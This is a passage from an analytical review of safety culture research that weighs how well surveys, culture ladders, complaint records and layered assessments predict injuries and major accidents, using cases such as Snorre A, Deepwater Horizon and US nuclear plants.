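The researchers first adjusted their results for age and gender, then added socioeconomic class, occupational group and lifestyle, and finally whether the worker had already had an accident by 2012. More safety climate problems went with more accidents at every step. The last adjustment matters most here because it comes close to testing whether survey scores add anything to the old injury log, which a haulage firm would want to know before paying for a survey. In the Danish cohort, the scores did add information. This last adjustment may have been too strict, because if a poor climate caused some of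 the earlier accidents, adjusting for them would also remove part of the effect of climate.

The results from American fire departments are less clear. Geczik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, analysed two rounds of a survey that departments had volunteered to take. The first covered 22,719 people in 275 departments in 2017 and 2018, and the second 16,882 people in 170 departments in 2019 and 2020. Staff rated management's commitment to safety and their supervisors' support for it, and the researchers converted each department's average into a score out of 100. Staff also reported whether they had been injured at work in the past 12 months.

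In the first round, each extra point for management commitment was associated with 2% lower odds of injury, and each extra point for supervisor support with 5% lower odds. These effects look small because one point is a small difference on either measure. A department that scored one standard deviation better than average would have about 17% lower odds of injury for management commitment and 20% lower for supervisor support.

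Most of these findings did not hold up. In the second round there was no clear link between injuries and supervisor support, and the link with management commitment was clear only among volunteer departments, where just 34 people had reported an injury. Even in the first round, the link with management commitment disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a department was career or volunteer. In that round, 17.5% of people in career departments reported an injury, against 8.8% in volunteer ones, and career departments gave their management lower scores (an average of 68.5 against 79.9). Pooling the two types would therefore produce a link between low scores and injuries even if there were none within either type.

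Workload might have a similar effect. Departments that answered more calls tended to score lower on management commitment, and busy firefighters have more chances to get hurt. The researchers adjusted their injury figures for age, sex, experience and rank, but not for the number of calls.

Geczik and colleagues describe safety climate as a well-established predictor of injury. Their own study could not have shown this in either round, because they asked about injuries that had already happened.

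### Other explanations for the link

Several things besides a real effect of climate could connect scores with injuries, and researchers need different designs to rule them out.

In most studies of individuals, the same person rates the safety climate and reports the injuries. Someone who is unhappy with the company may both rate the climate lower and remember more of their injuries, which would exaggerate the link between the two. Researchers can avoid this by taking injuries from medical or official records. Christian and colleagues compared the two kinds of study and found that, surprisingly, the correlation for individuals was stronger with records (−0.20) than with workers' own reports (−0.13). This bias therefore doesn't seem to explain the link with injuries, though only four of the results used records, and those studies may have differed in other ways. The link with safe behaviour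 is more doubtful, because 30 of the 31 results behind the figure of 0.49 relied on people rating how safely they themselves behaved.

Past injuries can lower climate scores, because people who see a colleague hurt learn something about how the company treats safety. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is the cause. Surveying workers before counting injuries reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a site with a dangerous machine may have injuries in 2023, poor scores in January 2024 because of them, and more injuries later in 2024 because nobody has replaced the machine. The survey would correctly predict the later injuries even though climate caused none of them. Researchers therefore also have to adjust for earlier injuries, as they did in the Danish cohort.

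Under-reporting works in the opposite direction, so the real link may be stronger than the published figures. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Those pressures are probably strongest where the climate is poor. Suppose a well-run depot has 20 injuries and its workers report 18 of them, while a badly run one has 40 and its workers report a third, or about 13. The badly run depot then appears safer, despite having twice as many injuries. Official records have the same problem because they also depend on someone reporting the injury. Managers who improve the climate should therefore expect reported injuries to rise at first.

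Min and colleagues found a pattern that may have a similar origin. Korean workers whose companies had unions were less likely to report a poor climate but more likely to report an injury. Perhaps workers with a union feel freer to report injuries, or perhaps workers are more likely to organise where the work is dangerous.

Researchers can also mistake individual answers for a property of the group. Two members of the same crew work in the same climate even if they score it differently, and the difference may come from temperament or an argument with the foreman. Averaging a crew's answers removes much of this noise, which is one reason group scores are more strongly linked to injuries than individual scores are. Another reason, which Beus and colleagues acknowledge, is that a crew has more injuries to count than one person does.

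The group figure of −0.39 rests on only 421 groups, and some of the studies behind it compared as few as eight or ten workplaces. With eight workplaces, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the small studies most likely to attract attention are those that overstate the link. Christian and colleagues used only published articles, while Beus and colleagues also looked for unpublished work, which may partly explain their lower group figures. Group results also cannot show who gets hurt, because the workers who complain most in the survey at a site with a poor climate might be the most careful people there.

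| Problem | Likely effect on the measured link | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The same person reports climate and injury | Stronger than it should be | Injuries from records, or scores from colleagues |
| Past injuries lower the scores | Stronger | Survey first, then adjust for earlier injuries |
| Dangerous work causes both poor scores and injuries | Stronger | Compare workplaces that do similar work |
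| A poor climate suppresses reports | Weaker | Count injuries that are hard to hide, such as amputations |
| Individual opinions stand in for the group's climate | Usually weaker | Check that members agree, then compare many groups |

None of the studies described here deals with every row. The Danish cohort study handles timing and earlier accidents best, but its workers reported their own accidents and the researchers used each worker's own view of the climate. Geczik and colleagues used departmental averages, so each person's answers had little effect on the score, but they asked about past injuries. A better study would survey a few hundred similar workplaces, average the answers at each, and then spend a year or two tracking injuries that nobody could conceal, adjusting for injuries in earlier years. To test whether improving the climate prevents injuries, researchers would also have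 to improve it at some of these workplaces, chosen at random, and leave the others alone.

### What follows for the layered model

These studies support a limited claim about the middle layer. Where staff think management takes safety seriously, people tend to get hurt somewhat less often. In at least one large study, this held for later accidents even after the researchers controlled for earlier ones. Guldenmund suspected that most questionnaires pick up a single general judgement of how much management cares about safety. Questions about management's commitment performed well in these studies, which suggests that he was right and that this judgement is worth asking about.

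The surveys' modest success in predicting injuries doesn't show that a core of basic assumptions lies beneath the perceptions they measure. Christian and colleagues tested a model in which climate and conscientiousness affect people's motivation and knowledge, which affect their behaviour, which affects injuries. It fitted the data acceptably without including any hidden beliefs. Cooper's model, which also has no hidden core, would fit too. The surveys' success is only weak evidence for Guldenmund's model, since he could have explained their failure just as easily.

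Beus and colleagues found that safety climate scores predicted injuries less well over longer periods, though they had only 11 results to go on. If the scores mainly reflected the basic assumptions at the core of a culture, which are supposed to stay stable for years, they should predict injuries about as well over two years as over six months, or better, since a longer period gives a steadier count. The pattern looks more like what a measure of current conditions would produce, because a new manager or a new machine can change those conditions within months.

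Testing the core would take a different kind of study. Assessors would infer the basic assumptions at each of several dozen similar plants, using the slow methods that Guldenmund and Schein describe, and record them before the year's injuries happened. Each plant would also take an ordinary climate survey. Some plants would presumably resemble the invented one, with positive survey answers but a dangerous underlying belief. If the core matters in the way the model implies, those plants should have more injuries than their survey scores and past records predict. If they don't, a company that wants to predict injuries could use the questionnaire and skip the months of observation.

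## Do culture assessments predict major accidents?

Nobody has yet shown that a culture assessment can predict a major accident. The most discouraging evidence comes from a few organisations that assessors happened to study shortly before something went wrong. Two larger studies are more encouraging, but they compared survey results from dozens of sites with lesser events, such as small fires and unplanned shutdowns, because disasters were too rare to count.

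### Snorre A

In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre A platform while working to reuse the well's slot. Gas blew out underwater, and the platform came very close to a major accident. Staff on the platform had answered a safety culture survey the year before.

In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared that survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The investigators found extensive weaknesses, including some in Statoil's management system. The survey had given no sign of these weaknesses and had described the platform in nearly opposite terms.

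Both sources may have been partly right. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, argue that the blowout became possible because safety-critical work had been caught up in a culture of improving business performance. They also credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. Workers who trusted their colleagues to handle danger would have been right about the rescue, even if they did not realise how badly the work on the well could go.

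Antonsen's comparison also uses the investigations as its standard, and they have weaknesses too. Knowing about the blowout could have affected what the investigators noticed. Norway's petroleum regulations had also referred to "health, safety and environment culture" since 2001, which gave investigators a ready-made explanation. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who use this concept to explain an accident may stop looking for other causes too early. That could explain some of the mismatch at Snorre A, but probably not most of it. The survey missed something important, since it reassured managers a year before they nearly lost the platform.

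### The helicopter squadron

Just after a helicopter squadron had undergone a safety culture assessment, one of its helicopters struck something with its rotor while taxiing. Researchers saw a chance to repeat Antonsen's comparison. They had no part in the accident investigation, so they could not have influenced it to match or contradict the assessment's results.

The assessors had used a "culture ladder", which describes what an organisation looks like at each level of maturity on a range of topics. Hearts and Minds, which Guldenmund used at the Dutch service company, is one such ladder. The written descriptions made the comparison easier because the researchers could take a topic from the ladder and look for it in the investigation report.

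The assessment rated the squadron as very mature on at least two topics that the investigators named as causes of the accident: how it balanced safety against the mission, and how it dealt with rule-breaking. The researchers concluded that an assessment based on a ladder has little predictive value, and that any value it has comes from reading its findings in reverse.

The first half of that conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the second half goes too far. If high ratings were a sign of danger, a regulator could invert the ladder and have a useful instrument, and two cases are not nearly enough to support that. A more modest explanation is that crews who regularly bend rules to complete a mission may sincerely see this as good judgement, and so choose the description of a mature squadron. The operators at the invented chemical plant would probably do the same, since they see keeping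 a vibrating pump running as competence.

The accident was also small compared with a blowout, so even a perfect match between the assessment and the investigation would have been weak evidence that culture assessments can predict disasters.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. BP operated the well. A contractor, Transocean, owned the rig and employed most of the people on board, including nine of those who died.

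Reviewers surveyed the Deepwater Horizon crew about safety culture from 12 to 16 March 2010, five weeks before the blowout. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) confirms this and quotes some of the results. The review covered hundreds of Transocean employees onshore and on four rigs, using interviews and a questionnaire. Lloyd's Register, which produced the review, told Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned it in November 2009 to understand its safety culture.

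The reviewers judged Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". A year after the blowout, the US Coast Guard criticised Transocean's "poor safety culture", according to *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011). The review's details were more worrying than its overall judgement, so comparing the two verdicts alone may exaggerate how badly it failed. Urbina (2010), in *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, reported that some workers thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One pointed out that the rig had never been in dry dock in its nine years.

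| Topic | The review in March 2010 | Investigators after the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | "Relatively strong" in many core aspects | "Poor safety culture" at Transocean |
| Maintenance | Some workers said drilling came first | Poor maintenance helped to prevent the crew from shutting down the well |
| Awareness of danger | Transocean's crews probably didn't know all the hazards, but might believe they did | People made critical decisions without fully appreciating how much depended on them |
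| Speaking up | 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations | Poor communication about risk between BP, Transocean and Halliburton |
| Well design and cement | Outside the review of Transocean | Poor risk management by BP, and unstable cement from the contractor Halliburton |

The third row stands out because the reviewers had inferred something close to a basic assumption. They wrote that crews "don't always know what they don't know", and that front-line workers may have believed they were fully aware of every hazard. At Macondo the crew monitored the well inadequately and, when it blew out, failed to send the mud and gas away from the rig in the first few minutes.

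Even so, it would have been hard to predict the blowout from the review. The remark about mindset applied to Transocean's crews in general, and only one of the four rigs had a disaster. If "relatively strong" meant compared with the other rigs, a manager who could visit only one of the four would probably have chosen a different one. The 46% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people on a typical rig would say the same, though it sounds alarming now. And no survey of Transocean's crew could have revealed that Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests.

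A separate equipment assessment for Transocean came closer to identifying the eventual problem. According to Urbina, it found that important parts of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000. Guidelines required a full inspection every three to five years.

### How much three cases can tell us

These cases show that a serious accident can happen soon after a reassuring assessment, but not how often this happens. Researchers usually revisit an assessment only after an accident, and a contradiction between the assessment and the accident investigation makes a more interesting article than agreement. Even if assessors correctly gave a warning before 80% of accidents, one in five would still follow a reassuring assessment, and researchers could easily find three such cases to write about. To estimate the failure rate, researchers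 would have to collect all the accidents at assessed sites, including those the assessors had warned about.

The cases do rule out the strong claim that a good rating makes an accident so unlikely that managers can relax. Few researchers would defend that claim, but a manager who has just paid for an assessment and received a good rating may well believe it.

These cases also do not show that the full layered method has failed. The assessors at Snorre A used a survey and those at the squadron used a ladder, neither of which is the research cycle that Guldenmund describes. Cooper observes that people who say they use the layered model mostly survey attitudes, sometimes adding interviews or focus groups, and that relatively few examine artefacts. The Deepwater Horizon review went further than most and produced the most perceptive finding of the three assessments.

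However, if nobody has carried out a full layered assessment before a major accident, the method has no successes either. Its supporters can fairly say that it remains untested, but a company that buys an assessment today is buying a promising but unproven idea. Cooper is more pessimistic and thinks inferring the core has proved very difficult, if not impossible, although he has a rival model.

### Fires and leaks at 62 sites

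Larger studies avoid hand-picked cases because researchers choose the sites before they know what will happen there. Payne and colleagues surveyed a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites rated 12 statements about process safety, some of them from the questionnaire the Baker panel had used at BP's refineries. The researchers compared each site's average rating with company records of environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage in the years before and after the survey.

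The company graded its incidents by severity. For example, a Level 1 fire caused less than $10,000 of damage, and Level 2 property damage cost between $10,000 and $150,000. Anything above that was Level 3, and these incidents were so rare that the researchers had to leave them out. Even with two years of data from 62 chemical sites, they therefore couldn't test whether culture assessments predict moderately expensive accidents, let alone disasters.

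The two statements that stood out were that the site did a good job of routine housekeeping and that health and safety problems were promptly corrected. Where staff agreed with the first, there were fewer Level 1 fires and explosions in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer Level 2 environmental releases (−0.42). For the second, the correlations were −0.34 and −0.29.

Most of the other results were close to zero. The study compared responses to 12 statements with three kinds of later incident at four grades of severity, making 144 comparisons. Five were statistically significant, but about seven would be by chance if the survey predicted nothing. The five findings may not all be flukes, because they all involved the same two statements, which were also linked to incidents before the survey, and a correlation as strong as −0.44 would appear by chance only about once in 3,000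 comparisons. The survey as a whole was a poor predictor, though two of its statements might be good ones. Someone would need to test those two again at a different company.

One statement that didn't predict incidents was that operators were empowered to take corrective action, including shutting down, if a safety device failed. This is close to the message on the poster at the invented chemical plant, that anyone can stop the job. Staff mostly agreed with the statement, rating it 4.2 out of 5 on average, and its correlations with later incidents ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Payne and colleagues suggest that statements like this one may not have predicted anything because so many workers at so many sites agreed with them. That explanation doesn't fit this statement very well, because its averages varied more between sites than the housekeeping averages did. Perhaps people can see whether a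 site is tidy, but don't find out whether they are really free to shut down a process until they try.

The study also doesn't show whether the survey could have improved on predictions made from the company's own incident records. Answers about housekeeping were linked almost as strongly to Level 1 fires in the year before the survey (−0.40) as to those in the year after. The researchers didn't report adjusting for earlier incidents or site size, although larger sites have more opportunities for fires.

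### US nuclear plants

Nuclear plants are a good place to test the idea because the industry popularised safety culture and keeps unusually detailed records. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) used survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants in the United States. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site in the summer of 2010, and an average of 46 per site answered. The final questionnaire had 60 statements on nine topics, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and a questioning attitude.

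The researchers then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Some came from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and others from the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Eight of the 11 appear below.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
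| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that pointed to a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Injuries serious enough to affect someone's work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

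With 63 sites, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six of the 11 measures met that threshold in 2010 and seven did in 2011. Morrow and colleagues report that correlations tended to be stronger in the same year as the survey, but the 11 correlations for the overall survey score averaged −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. This is mildly encouraging for prediction, because a correlation that arose only from recent bad news lowering people's scores should have weakened by the following year.

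This is the best evidence so far that a survey can identify plants that will have more reactor problems, but it has three weaknesses.

First, several of the outcomes are other people's opinions. NRC inspectors decide whether a finding points to a wider weakness, and the regulator treats those judgements as related to safety culture. If staff and inspectors both think badly of a plant, the survey results will match the inspectors' judgements, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the survey can predict an event. Shutdowns, lost production and chemical impurities are better tests because they depend less on anyone's view of the culture. The survey score predicted all three in 2011.

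Second, the researchers didn't test whether, among plants with the same record in 2010, those with low survey scores tended to have more shutdowns in 2011.

Third, some of the more impressive figures come from fitting all nine survey topics to each measure at once, and a fit like this also picks up chance patterns. Nine random numbers for each of 63 sites would explain about 15% of the differences between sites on average. The nine topics explained 20% of the differences in unplanned shutdowns in 2011, which is not much more. They explained 48% of the differences in concerns taken to the regulator, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

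Survey scores showed no link with injuries in 2010, and the link in 2011 just missed statistical significance. Morrow and colleagues suggest that injury rates are less relevant to safety culture than their other measures. Their figures don't really establish this, because the 2011 correlation with injuries (−0.25) is almost the same as the one with unplanned shutdowns (−0.27).

They caution that their results are exploratory, that a survey is only one possible indicator of culture and not a full assessment, and that no accepted threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

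### Precursors instead of disasters

None of the nuclear plants in that study had a disaster in 2010 or 2011, and the chemical company's worst incidents were too few to analyse. Both studies used precursors, which are smaller, more frequent events that researchers expect to be more common where a disaster is more likely. Morrow and colleagues point out that these events provide more data than accidents do and vary more between plants.

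When precursors stand in for disasters, researchers have to show that culture scores predict precursors and that precursors predict disasters. The nuclear and chemical studies address only the first link. Even if both links are real, the combined link may be weak. Suppose culture scores have a correlation of −0.3 with precursors, and precursors have a correlation of 0.3 with disasters. If culture affects disasters only through those precursors, the correlation between culture scores and disasters is −0.09.

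A good precursor has to be an event that can lead to the disaster. A small gas leak is a reasonable candidate because explosions at gas plants often start as leaks that somebody failed to stop, whereas a cut finger is a poor one. Other events could indicate either good or bad safety. An unplanned reactor shutdown shows that something went wrong, but also that operators or automatic systems stopped the reactor as intended. A plant whose operators were reluctant to shut down would record fewer shutdowns but be more dangerous, like the invented plant with its empty stoppage log. This matters less when automatic systems trigger the shutdown. Similarly, staff may take more concerns to the regulator because they distrust their managers, or because they trust the regulator.

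Companies can also take too much comfort from precursors. In its 2009 sustainability review, BP reported that injury rates and spills had both fallen by about 75% since 1999, according to the National Commission. Spills are much closer to a blowout than injuries are, yet the Macondo well blew out the following year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that Norway's petroleum regulator noticed a similar pattern in many of its investigations. Before major accidents, companies had repeatedly seen clear signs that their safety barriers were deteriorating but hadn't found them alarming, partly because they took a falling number of incidents as proof that the barriers were sound.

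Researchers may therefore do better to predict the condition of the barriers than the number of incidents. An overdue inspection of a blowout preventer matters even if nothing has leaked yet. Overdue inspections are also common enough to count, so researchers could test whether rigs with poor culture scores in one year have more of them in the next.

### What a warning would be worth

Even if researchers solved all these problems and produced an assessment that predicted disasters well, most of its warnings would be false alarms because disasters are rare.

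In a hypothetical group of 10,000 industrial sites, 1 in 100 has a major accident each year. That rate is very high, but it keeps the numbers simple. In this example, a culture assessment flags 80% of the sites that will have an accident and clears 80% of those that won't.

| | Accident within a year | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
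| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,060 flagged sites, 80 (about 4%) have an accident during the year. Managers of the other 96% may well complain that the assessors were wrong about their sites. If the accident rate across all sites were 1 in 1,000, only about 0.4% of the flagged sites would have an accident.

An 80% success rate is also a generous assumption. Suppose instead that culture scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with sites' underlying tendency to have major accidents, similar to the stronger half of the nuclear results. If both followed bell curves, flagging the worst-scoring fifth of sites would catch a little under half of the accidents, and about 2.4% of flagged sites would have one.

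Closing a plant or dismissing its manager because of such a flag alone would be wrong, but a regulator could use the flag to decide which sites to inspect first. In the table, a flagged site is about 15 times as likely to have an accident as a cleared one, and the flagged sites, which are a fifth of the total, have four-fifths of the accidents.

Suppose a thorough inspection costs $100,000 and prevents a quarter of the accidents that would otherwise happen. Inspecting every flagged site would cost $206 million and prevent 20 accidents, or about $10 million per accident prevented. Inspecting the same number of sites at random would prevent about five, at roughly $40 million each. Targeting flagged sites would therefore make inspections four times as effective, even though nearly all the flags are false alarms.

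A regulator could also use it as the first of two checks. A second check that was equally accurate and independent of the first would flag 64 of the 80 sites that were heading for an accident and 396 of the 1,980 that weren't, so about 14% of the sites that failed both checks would have an accident. Independence is hard to achieve, though. A second questionnaire to the same workers would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, so an inspection of pipes, alarms and maintenance records would be a better choice.

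The cleared sites also need some attention, because 20 of the 100 accidents happen there. Snorre A and the squadron may simply have been sites of this kind. A regulator who stopped inspecting cleared sites might make accidents there more likely.

Acting on the flags would also make the assessment look less accurate than it is. If inspections prevented half of the 80 accidents at flagged sites, 60 accidents would remain, 40 of them at flagged sites. A researcher who looked only at the final figures would conclude that the assessment had flagged the sites of two-thirds of the accidents instead of four-fifths, and that only 2% of flagged sites had an accident. To judge the assessment fairly, researchers would need to know what each site changed after receiving its results.

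## Which layers tell us most about accident risk?

The outermost layer has the best evidence behind it. What people do and the systems they work within seem to predict who will get hurt better than what staff say in surveys. The core ranks lower mostly because hardly anyone has tested it. No convincing test has yet shown that any layer predicts major accidents.

### Cooper's ranking

In his 2016 review of three decades of research, Cooper tried to rank the components of safety culture. He compared each one with recorded incidents, recorded injuries or observed behaviour, in what he called a "survival of the fittest" test. Components with reliable links to these outcomes survived. Those with weak or inconsistent links were "critically wounded", and those that nobody had properly examined were "missing in action". He excluded every study that relied on people's own reports of their accidents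 or behaviour, which removed most of the research.

| Ingredient | Layer | Cooper's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management systems | Artefacts | Survived | Incidents before and after companies adopted them |
| Behaviour | Artefacts | Survived | Programmes to change how people work |
| Safety climate | Espoused values | Critically wounded | A few studies, with mixed results |
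| Attitudes | Espoused values | Critically wounded | Weak links with accidents and behaviour |
| Values and norms | Espoused values | Missing in action | No usable study |
| Basic assumptions | Core | Not in the test | None |

Cooper reports that only 12 of 141 safety climate studies tried to compare scores with recorded outcomes. He rightly calls this damning, but it is a criticism of the researchers. The other 129 studies are not evidence that climate surveys fail to predict outcomes, because they did not try to make the comparison.

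Some of the studies that did check were discouraging. Using 41,608 survey answers from 19 industries, Smith and colleagues found a link between safety climate and injury claims, but it disappeared once they adjusted for how dangerous each industry was. In a study by Dyreborg and Mikkelsen, the companies with the highest survey scores went on to have more accidents than the others. Neitzel and colleagues observed aircraft maintenance crews working at height and found that sites with a better climate followed the fall protection rules more closely, but individual workgroups with a better climate followed them less closely.

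Cooper also excluded studies that measured climate first and behaviour a few months later, including Johnson's, on the grounds that researchers should have measured both at the same time. That might be reasonable for studying how people's current views relate to their actions, but it leaves out studies that bear directly on prediction.

Some surveys do seem to predict later incidents. He thinks this is because managers see the results, set goals and fix problems, and those actions predict the improvement. But if managers concentrated on their worst sites, those sites should improve most, which would weaken the link between bad scores and later incidents. His explanation works only if the sites with good scores also act most on their results.

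### Did the winners face the same test?

For management systems and behaviour, Cooper relies instead on records of incidents falling over time. A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and auditing the results. Cooper cites a study of shipping from 1993 to 2006 that found fewer incidents after an international safety code came in. He also cites Chevron's own figures, which showed injuries and spills falling between 2004 and 2011. Incidents might have fallen anyway as ships and equipment improved. BP also reported falling injuries and spills in the years before the Macondo blowout.

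His evidence on behaviour comes mostly from behavioural safety programmes, where observers typically record how safely people work and give them feedback. He reports very large effects on behaviour and injuries, citing his own 2009 analysis. But he found no studies linking programmes aimed at process safety behaviour to incidents, so his evidence supports this ingredient only for everyday injuries.

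These are mostly studies of what happens when a company changes something, whereas the survey studies test whether a score is associated with later events. Lecturing drivers about their attitudes may do very little for road safety, yet a survey of drivers might still identify the haulage firm that pushes them hardest. Cooper does cite one fairer comparison, a review by Lund and Aarø covering 596 interventions, in which changing people's surroundings affected behaviour much more than trying to change their attitudes. That finding can help a manager decide where to spend money, but it doesn't settle what an assessor should measure.

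Cooper has a stake in the result. His review found his own rival model "supported by large scale studies" but judged the three-layer model "not supported by the evidence". One of the four works he cites in support of his model is his own 2008 paper, *Risk Weighted Safety Culture Profiling*, which presents an assessment method "in the form of a case study". B-Safe Management Solutions, a behavioural safety business, published the review, and a biographical note from 2002 describes Cooper as president of B-Safe Ltd., a British consulting firm. He says he did the work as an independent researcher. These interests don't make him wrong, but they give readers a good reason to check his reasoning.

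Others who do not use his model have tended towards the same view. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, argued that shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do, and that most of the effective remedies concern the conditions people work in.

Cooper's verdict on the layered model still goes further than his test allows. The two factors that did well at predicting injuries, management systems and behaviour, both belong to the model's outer layer. Attitudes and climate, which belong to the middle layer, did poorly, and the test didn't include the core. This is a problem for people who sell surveys as a view of the core, but it doesn't refute the idea that there is a core.

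### Records made for other purposes

If the outer layer is the most informative, assessors may not need to ask staff anything. They could instead use complaints, repair logs and overtime sheets, which organisations already keep for other purposes and which are not written to influence an assessment.

Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, tried this with complaint letters to British hospitals. They asked 137 National Health Service trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, for 50 complaints each from 2013. Fifty-nine trusts supplied a total of 2,017 usable letters. Two psychology graduates read them and graded every clinical problem, such as a wrong diagnosis or poor hygiene, from 1 for low severity to 3 for high. Other problems, such as parking, scored 0. Each trust's score was the average for all its problems.

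The researchers compared these scores with a published mortality ratio, the number of patients who died divided by the number expected to die given their risks. Trusts with more severe complaints tended to have more excess deaths, with a correlation of 0.27. The number of complaints, how negative their wording was, and the results of a patient survey showed no clear link with mortality.

Reader and Gillespie then tested whether complaints added anything to what staff had reported. Staff evaluations of care, incident reports and the size of the trust together explained about 3% of the differences in mortality. Adding the patient measures raised this to about 18%, after allowing for the larger number of measures. Most safety culture research does not test whether a new source improves on the old ones.

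Staff surveys also did reasonably well. In the final analysis, trusts whose staff rated the care poorly had more excess deaths, even after the researchers accounted for the complaints. The number of incident reports staff filed did not help identify trusts with more excess deaths, perhaps because a high number may mean either that staff make many errors or that they are willing to admit them. Cooper's poor opinion of surveys therefore doesn't fully apply to hospitals, at least when the questions are about patients' care.

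Fewer than half the trusts sent letters, and each sent only about 34 on average, so a few terrible cases could shift a trust's score. With four patient measures, there was nearly a one-in-five chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one would show a link by luck, although severity held up better in the later analysis. The researchers also didn't test whether one year's complaints could forecast the next year's deaths. Families complain when someone dies after a mistake, so some letters may describe the same failures that raised the mortality ratio. If so, severe complaints would be a good warning sign but less clearly a measure of culture.

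Reader and Gillespie suggest that severe complaints might reflect culture in another way. Many patients write to complain about a serious error only as a last resort, so a severe complaint may also be a sign that the hospital didn't deal with the problem when it happened. This is plausible, but their data can't distinguish a hospital that makes more errors from one that ignores them.

*Predicting patient complaints in hospital settings* (Kline, Willness and Ghali, 2008) compared patients who had complained with similar patients who hadn't, across 45 units in four hospitals. It found no association between complaints and the unit's score on a staff survey of safety culture. The complexity of the patient's case appeared to matter more.

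Differences between records could reveal more than any single record. Complaints expose what *Patient‐Centered Insights* (Gillespie and Reader, 2018) calls blind spots, including errors of omission and problems before admission or after discharge. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) linked five years of complaints at a large London hospital to staff incident reports, patient by patient, to find where the two overlapped. If patients on one ward keep describing serious errors that its staff never report, the staff may be afraid to report them, too busy, or so used to them that they no longer count them as errors. Only the last of these is a basic assumption, and an assessor would still have to find out which explanation was right.

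### Do shared beliefs cause accidents?

Many people think the core matters even if it is hard to measure. For example, a report for the US Federal Railroad Administration by Morrow and Coplen (2017) starts from the position that safety culture can influence safety outcomes. The best argument for this is that expectations guide what people look for. Reiman (2010) describes this in *Typical Biases and Their Significance in Safety Management Approaches*, and explains that it makes people likely to confirm their expectations and neglect anything that contradicts them. A crew that expects vibrating pumps to be harmless will not investigate one, so it never collects the evidence that might change its mind.

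Before the Challenger accident, for example, NASA's staff saw the pressure to launch more often as a matter of workload, according to Vaughan's study as described in Reiman and Rollenhagen's 2017 chapter *Safety Culture*. They didn't think they were trading safety for speed. If a manager had asked them whether schedules came before safety, they would have sincerely said no, and the manager would have been misled.

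At Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust that became notorious for poor care, leaders believed they were meeting the required standards despite many internal signs that they weren't. NHS Providers' *Culture and problem sensing* reports that they neglected more than 900 incident reports from staff about understaffing and other dangers. Their belief seems to have affected what they noticed, but senior staff also came under pressure to help produce favourable accounts, so some of those who went along with the leaders probably didn't share the belief. An outsider could have raised the alarm by counting the reports, without knowing what anyone believed.

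Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, objects to treating culture as a cause. She follows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who saw culture as the context in which people's actions make sense rather than a force that produces them. She also thinks talk of safety culture tends to shift responsibility onto the workers with the least authority and to hide conflicts over money and power.

Her history of the term gives two examples. After the Bhopal disaster, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, Union Carbide had a similar accident at a sister plant in West Virginia, where inspectors then found hundreds of longstanding violations. After the Texas City explosion, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. The Baker panel traced the fatigue to a policy of relying on routine overtime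 instead of hiring more people. Blaming tired workers with poor habits would have overlooked the refinery's staffing budget.

Silbey is right about these cases, but they are arguments against blaming the wrong people. She concedes that talk about culture need not focus on workers. Executives have assumptions too, and might assume that a refinery can run on overtime indefinitely. An assessor who studied only control room staff would miss this, so her criticism is also a reason to study executives. Her broader claim that culture is only context is harder to reconcile with using culture to predict accidents, but researchers can still compare places with different contexts and see which have more accidents.

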